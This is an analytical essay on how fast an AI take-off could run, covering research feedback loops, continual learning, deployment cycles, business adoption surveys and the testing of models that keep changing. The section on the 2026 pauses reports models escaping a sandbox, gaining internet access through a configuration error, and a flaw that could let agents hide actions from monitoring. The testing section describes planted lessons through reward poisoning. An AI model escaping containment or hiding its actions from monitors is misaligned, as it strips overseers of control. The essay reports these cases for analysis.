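Progress can speed up because a laboratory keeps adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue with both held fixed. Their condition is

r × g × k > 1

where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, g is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, and k is the number of points the index gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They take k to be about 6.5 and conclude that g has to be at least 15%, which implies that r is close to 1. From what AI engineers report about their productivity, they estimate that g has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents.

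If r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles for the pace of progress to stay steady. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so the better models increase it by only about half. The rest of the doubling has to come from more people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it relies on the kind of self-reported productivity that METR distrusts. They see ample evidence that g has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon. METR later found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled, but this doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, since Anthropic was adding people and chips throughout.

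The loop could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can lower the cost of only one. Even if that step became free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI should help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing software run faster, and less with new model designs.

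### Which would come first

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job like a person. Kokotajlo expected the automated researchers to then discover how to give AI that ability. Patel finds this very implausible. In his December 2025 essay, he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could work out how to build those abilities, which people have been trying to do for most of a century.

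But an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention has. The people who built the first program to beat the best Go players could not beat those players themselves. And by September 2026, models had solved an open problem in mathematics without learning as children do, so they can do original work without that ability.

Patel's objection is stronger as a claim about what research involves. A researcher who spends six months on a project learns on the job which results to trust and which ideas are worth the computing power. If AI systems can't learn this way, people have to keep choosing the experiments. This fits the evidence from 2026, which shows AI completing well-defined tasks while people set the direction.

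Whether automated AI research comes before continual learning depends on how much of the research is automated. Partial automation has already arrived, and has gone faster than Greenblatt expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Full automation may require the ability to learn on the job, in which case it can't come first. But people with AI assistants could find a method of continual learning without full automation, and much of Kokotajlo's forecast would still hold. The growth spurt is the part most in doubt, because a method meant to help a model over six months of work is slow to test, and AI assistance should help least with problems of that kind.

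### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed goes further than Patel and argues that automated research would not quickly produce general superintelligence, even if the research itself succeeded. He reasons that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most kinds of work. Greater sample efficiency can't help, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist, and simulation can't create it. Models can get it only by working in the economy, or in parts of it that a laboratory has rebuilt for itself, such as its own factories.

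Reed argues that practice is important by pointing to how uneven models are. One that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam could still lose consistently at noughts and crosses. He thinks most text describes a task without recording how anyone did it. A model that trains on the plentiful online advice about the board game Dominion, for example, learns how to write good advice rather than how to win. Programming is the exception, because published code is the work itself.

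He gives two reasons why simulation won't fill the gap. The first is that an AI in a data centre can't tell whether it is getting better at a task it has no access to. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The second reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that customers reveal what they want only through their choices, so a simulation has no information about demand for a product that doesn't exist yet.

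Several systems have learned a great deal from tasks they set themselves. AlphaZero became stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, which also determine who has won. SEAL wrote its own training material and remembered more as a result, but it needed questions with known answers. In mathematics, Lean can check each step. Self-generated practice works where something other than the model's own assessment determines whether an attempt succeeded, which is consistent with Reed's argument.

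Many tasks, however, are harder to simulate than chess but easier than an election. A simulator can get the physics of a warehouse roughly right, and a model can play a bank customer well enough for another model to practise following the bank's rules. Reed's argument is most convincing for work such as negotiation and strategy, where success depends on how particular people react, and much less convincing for engineering.

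He also dismisses sample efficiency too quickly. Efficient learning is useless without data, but it determines how much data a model needs once it is deployed. A model that could learn from a few dozen court cases might get them from one law firm, whereas one that needed a million times as many could not get enough from all the firms in the country. If research in a data centre produced the first kind of model, very little deployment might be enough.

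Reed replies that the researchers couldn't produce it, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. But they would have some real problems to use. A laboratory could let a model study the first months of an old project and then test the model on what happened next, and it could also use its own staff's work. A method chosen this way might not work in a hospital, and Reed is right that the only sure test is to try it there.

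Cunningham and colleagues formalize his conclusion. They separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while its other skills lagged for lack of data. METR's index can't rule this out at Anthropic, because it mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

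### How the two loops could feed each other

Better research would let models learn more from deployment. A more sample-efficient model would learn more from each day of work, and if a model needed half as much computing power, twice as many copies could run on the same chips. But in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, technologik argues that the difficulties of getting models permitted, adopted and integrated remain even if a laboratory develops them faster.

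Deployment in turn helps research by paying for chips and supplying data. Cunningham and colleagues add up the effects of three channels. The first is the research loop. In the second, better models bring in more revenue, which leads to more training data and training computing. In the third, revenue leads to more computing for experiments and AI researchers. If the effects total more than 1, progress accelerates by itself.

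With g at 9%, the research loop contributes about 0.6, so the other two channels would need to contribute only 0.4 between them. Experience from work belongs to the second channel and has the same role as in the earlier model of experience and demand. A deployment loop far too weak to cause an explosion alone could therefore be enough to cause one when combined with the other loops. Nobody has good measurements of these two channels, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

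The two loops already overlap in AI research, which is itself a job. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic owns the records of their work, can train on them without a customer's permission, and can check many of the results within hours. If models learn any job from the pooled experience of their copies, AI research is likely to be among the first.

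## What would set the speed of the take-off

The speed of a deployment-driven take-off depends on how long each cycle of improvement takes and how much the model gains from it. In each cycle, copies of the model work, the outcomes of their decisions arrive, and the developer pools what the copies learned, tests the new version and releases it. Research agents can often find out within hours whether their work succeeded, while a copy that negotiates contracts may have to wait months.

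If each cycle takes T years and multiplies capability by G, then in t years capability grows by a factor of

G^(t/T)

Cursor's five-hour cycle allows 1,752 rounds a year. If each round improved the model by only 0.1%, its capability would grow almost sixfold over the year. With two rounds a year, each would have to multiply capability by 2.4 to produce the same growth.

### Waiting for outcomes

The times in this table are rough, except for Cursor's, and individual cases vary a great deal.

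| Work | Time for one round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Small software changes at Cursor | 5 hours | 17,520 |
| A sale to a large company | 6 months | 20 |
| A lawsuit that goes to trial | 2½ years | 4 |
| Clinical trials of a new drug | 7 years | 1 |

If a sale takes six months, a million copies of an AI still get only two rounds of feedback a year, but they can learn much more from each round. Suppose a developer wants to find the best of 1,000 sales pitches, each of which works about 10% of the time. If a million copies make one attempt each, every pitch gets 1,000 attempts, which measures its success rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. In the second round, the developer tests the best 100 pitches, and the standard error falls to 0.3 points. In the third, it tests the best ten 100,000 times each, and the standard error falls to 0.1 points. After 18 months,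 the developer can tell a pitch that works 10% of the time from one that works 10.3% of the time. A salesperson who made 100 attempts a year would need a thousand years to try one pitch 100,000 times.

This works because the developer could list all the pitches in advance, but often the next question depends on the last answer. If a company learns in June that customers dislike its contract, it can't start testing a better one until July, however many copies of the AI it runs.

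The copies don't all have to start on the same day. If some begin a new sale every day, then after the first six months outcomes arrive daily, and the developer can update the model daily too. But each outcome still concerns a decision from six months earlier, so a new approach that a copy tries today can't affect the model for another six months. The data would also come from an outdated version of the model, since the developer would have updated it more than a hundred times by the time a sale closed. Jackson and colleagues keep Cursor's cycle short partly so that the model learns from attempts by its current version, because older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

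The earlier model of experience and demand can show how much such a delay matters. In its middle case, where αβ equals 1, pooled experience grows exponentially. Let c be the growth rate if every lesson reached all the copies at once, and let d be the delay between a piece of work and the release of a model that has learned from it. The number of copies at work then depends on what the model had learned d earlier, so the actual growth rate, r, is

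r = c × e^(−rd)

The next table assumes that experience would double every month if there were no delay. In the last column, the developer has ten times as many copies at every level of capability. Both columns ignore the limit on inference capacity.

| Delay | Doubling time | Doubling time with ten times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 0.1 months |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 0.5 months |
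| 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 years | 8.0 months | 4.4 months |

Ten times as many copies make growth ten times as fast if there is no delay, but less than twice as fast if there is a two-year delay. A delay matters much less when growth is slow to begin with. If experience would double once a year without a delay, a one-week delay would add about five days to the doubling time.

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever described one way to avoid some of the waiting. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model working on a long task learns nothing until it finishes and receives a score. A value function lets it learn sooner by estimating, partway through, how well the task is going. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know she made a mistake. Patel replied that, according to DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, such estimates may be hard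 to learn because a task can develop in so many ways. Sutskever thought this showed too little faith in deep learning.

A value function for lawsuits could be trained on old cases, so training wouldn't have to wait for new ones to be decided. But old cases contain only strategies that lawyers have tried, so its estimates would be least reliable for new strategies. And if copies of the AI tried to maximize those estimates, they might find arguments that scored well but didn't persuade judges.

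New employees learn a lot before they see the final outcomes of their work. Patel guessed that the people Sutskever hires become net productive within six months. Much of what they learn in that time comes from colleagues' corrections, which arrive within hours. A model that learned like a person could use the same corrections, so slow outcomes needn't stop it from becoming as good as an experienced worker. Slow outcomes would matter more after that, because colleagues can't correct a strategy that is better than any they know. They would therefore limit how far a model could surpass experienced workers much more than how many jobs it could learn.

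### How fast employers would take on copies

Copies of an AI can learn a job only where somebody employs them. Patel expects firms to take on true learners faster than they hire new staff. He thinks AI isn't more widely used today because the models aren't good enough yet, and he calls it "cope" to blame the slow spread of technology. He quotes Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, and says that AGI could do whatever they do. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel expects that companies would spend trillions on AI workers of the same ability.

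Sutskever was less sure about the speed, because the world is large. He told Patel that different parts of it move at different speeds, and that regulation might stop companies from deploying a fast-learning AI despite strong pressure to do so. He expected economic growth to be faster in countries with friendlier rules.

The comparison with immigrants supports both of them. An immigrant programmer may start work within weeks, while an immigrant doctor often has to requalify first, however good she is. Faster workers also don't always make a firm faster. A builder with a perfect AI accountant still has to wait for planning permission and for concrete to set. In another conversation with Patel, Besiroglu made a similar point about whole economies. He compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous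 changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

The US Census Bureau asks employers whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It was 24.2% in the next survey, but by then an executive order had made the bureau change the wording to "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% at the same time, though the data don't show that the new name caused this. Large firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates an average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 21% to 24% for firms with fewer than 50.

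Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover different firms and use different questions. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, but the figure appears to cover only customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. In a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

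Most of this use is shallow. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs group had fully integrated AI into their main operations. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in three years. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as does their card spending. Agents that worked around the clock without human direction would use tokens more evenly. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending among Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October 2026. If that continued, spending would grow by about 22% a year, which is healthy for a tool but very slow if businesses were using AI as a new workforce.

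All these figures describe models that an employee has to direct. A firm may give up on such a model because it keeps making the same mistake, which a model that truly learned from its mistakes would not do. So Patel is right that slow adoption today is poor evidence of how fast employers would adopt a model that learns.

Some obstacles would remain, however. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports that 20.3% of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used AI in 2025, with little use in construction, transport and hotels. Among large firms the share was 52.1%. Small firms can buy the same models, so the models' ability alone can't explain the difference. Large firms are more likely to use AI partly because they have more departments that might use it, but they also have more money and more people who can set the software up.

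An explosion wouldn't need most firms to take part. If a quarter of the firms in an occupation employed copies of the model and let the developer learn from them, the model could learn that occupation. Slow adoption would therefore delay the economic effects more than the learning, although the developer would also earn less money to spend on chips.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A lawyer writing in Mint argues that if a model keeps learning, safety tests before release can show only what it could do when it was tested. He cites an experiment with the MIT system SEAL in which a model with a billion weights went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving more than 70%. The researchers had picked a few puzzles that such a model could learn with the right settings, but a test before the training would still not have indicated the result.

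The lawyer also expects rules based on computing power to stop working. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with a billion weights would have to train on about 1.7 quadrillion tokens to reach that threshold, so one that learned dangerous skills in a single workplace would probably never come near it. This gap matters less for Patel's argument, because the large model that pools everyone's experience would be above the threshold from the start.

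The Act allows for systems that keep learning. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, require a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider described in its first assessment don't count as substantial. A bank could perhaps describe in advance how a credit-scoring model will adjust to new customers, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a model meant to learn every job.

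Developers' safety policies are also designed for models that change slowly. A 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, called for a full assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A developer that released a new version every five hours would release nearly 900 in that time.

Updating a model after release can do harm. The more its weights change, the more likely it is to forget its safety training, according to the article in Mint. Pooling can spread a bad habit to every copy, as it did at Cursor. An attacker could also plant a lesson, for instance by hiring copies and rewarding them whenever they approved invoices from a certain supplier. Simple averaging would dilute both the planted lesson and any rare discoveries, so a developer that finds a way to preserve the discoveries must also be able to distinguish them from planted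 lessons.

Rare faults are hard to find before release. Suppose an update makes the model fail at one task in 10,000. A test with 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and the developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If 20 million copies each did 40 tasks a day, the fault would cause 80,000 failures a day.

Short tests can run at the same time, so adding more takes more computing power and hardly any more time. But to learn whether a new version manages a six-month project better than the old one, the developer has to wait six months or trust a simulation. The developer could update only 1% of the copies first, but would still have to wait for problems to appear.

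A week of checks after every update would reduce Cursor's 1,752 rounds a year to about 50. Learning would slow less than 35-fold, because the copies would keep gathering experience during the checks and the next update could use all of it. By the equation above, a week's delay makes a large difference only if experience would otherwise double within a few weeks. Testing would therefore slow the fastest explosions most, but a developer in the middle of one would also have the strongest commercial reason to skip the tests.

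The law could change that incentive by making somebody pay for the harm. The lawyer in Mint compares AI models to electricity, where the supplier's liability ends at the customer's meter. He would hold developers responsible for safeguards that survive continual learning, and hold businesses that train a model further strictly liable for what it does. That would work for a private model that learns at one law firm, but it would work badly for a pooled model, which may have learned the harmful behavior at a different firm from the one that causes or suffers the harm.

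### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted the training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused this work and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their own environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed these flaws.

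So a developer can stop its own loop for at least eleven days. Sutskever predicted in November 2025 that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once their models began to feel powerful, and these pauses fit that prediction. But both pauses came after a model had got out, and a developer might not always notice when that happens. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

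A deployment-driven loop would be easier to interrupt in one respect. The developer could stop releasing new weights without cutting off customers, because existing copies could keep working with the old ones. The developer might still lose some customers to a rival that kept updating its model. The copies would also keep gathering experience, and if the developer later used all of it, the first update would be unusually large and hard to test.

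### Scenario one: months

A take-off within months would require an efficient learner that was nearly complete when it appeared, and a developer that already had enough chips to run millions of copies. Customers would have to let the developer train on their work. Most of the learning would have to come from quick feedback, such as colleagues' corrections or a reliable value function, and checks between updates could take no more than a few days. Under these conditions, the model could match experienced workers in most office jobs within months, but it would still have to wait for results before it could surpass the best people in a field like drug development.

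Outside observers would first see one model improve at many unrelated jobs at once, between major releases. Businesses' token use would stop falling at weekends, because copies of the model would work without people directing them. The price of renting chips would rise sharply. The Census Bureau's survey might show very little change, since a firm that replaced its chatbot with a hundred AI employees would report using AI both before and after.

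### Scenario two: several years

In this scenario, continual learning arrives in flawed versions that gradually improve, as Patel expects, and checks between updates take weeks. Copies of the AI first learn jobs where results come quickly, then move into other fields as employers come to trust them and regulators allow it. The supply of chips has to keep growing quickly, but the developer never needs a huge number of spare chips at once. Patel's estimate that human-level continual learning might take until the early or mid-2030s fits this scenario.

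The earliest sign would be cycles like Cursor's in other work with fast feedback, such as customer support and bookkeeping. Employers might then start paying more for a copy that had worked for them for a year than for a new one, which makes little sense with today's models. The gap between occupations would also grow. AI bookkeepers might need no supervision by the time AI litigators had been through only two or three rounds of trials.

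### Scenario three: decades

A take-off would last decades if models went on needing far more examples than people do, or if most firms refused to share their experience. It would also be slow if learning on the job needed several separate breakthroughs. Erdil told Patel in 2025 that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this slightly earlier. Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained one major ability about every three years, or with every thousandfold increase in training computation. He thought this computation could grow only another 1,000 to 10,000 times before its cost became a sizeable share of the world's output. By that estimate, more computation would add roughly one more major ability, and any others would have to come more slowly. Both men still expected explosive economic growth in the end, driven more by changes throughout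 the economy than by the intelligence of any one system.

The use of AI would spread while its effects stayed small. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. At that pace, AI would take about 150 years to double productivity. Firms would keep experienced staff to correct the models, and those staff would make the same corrections to each new version.
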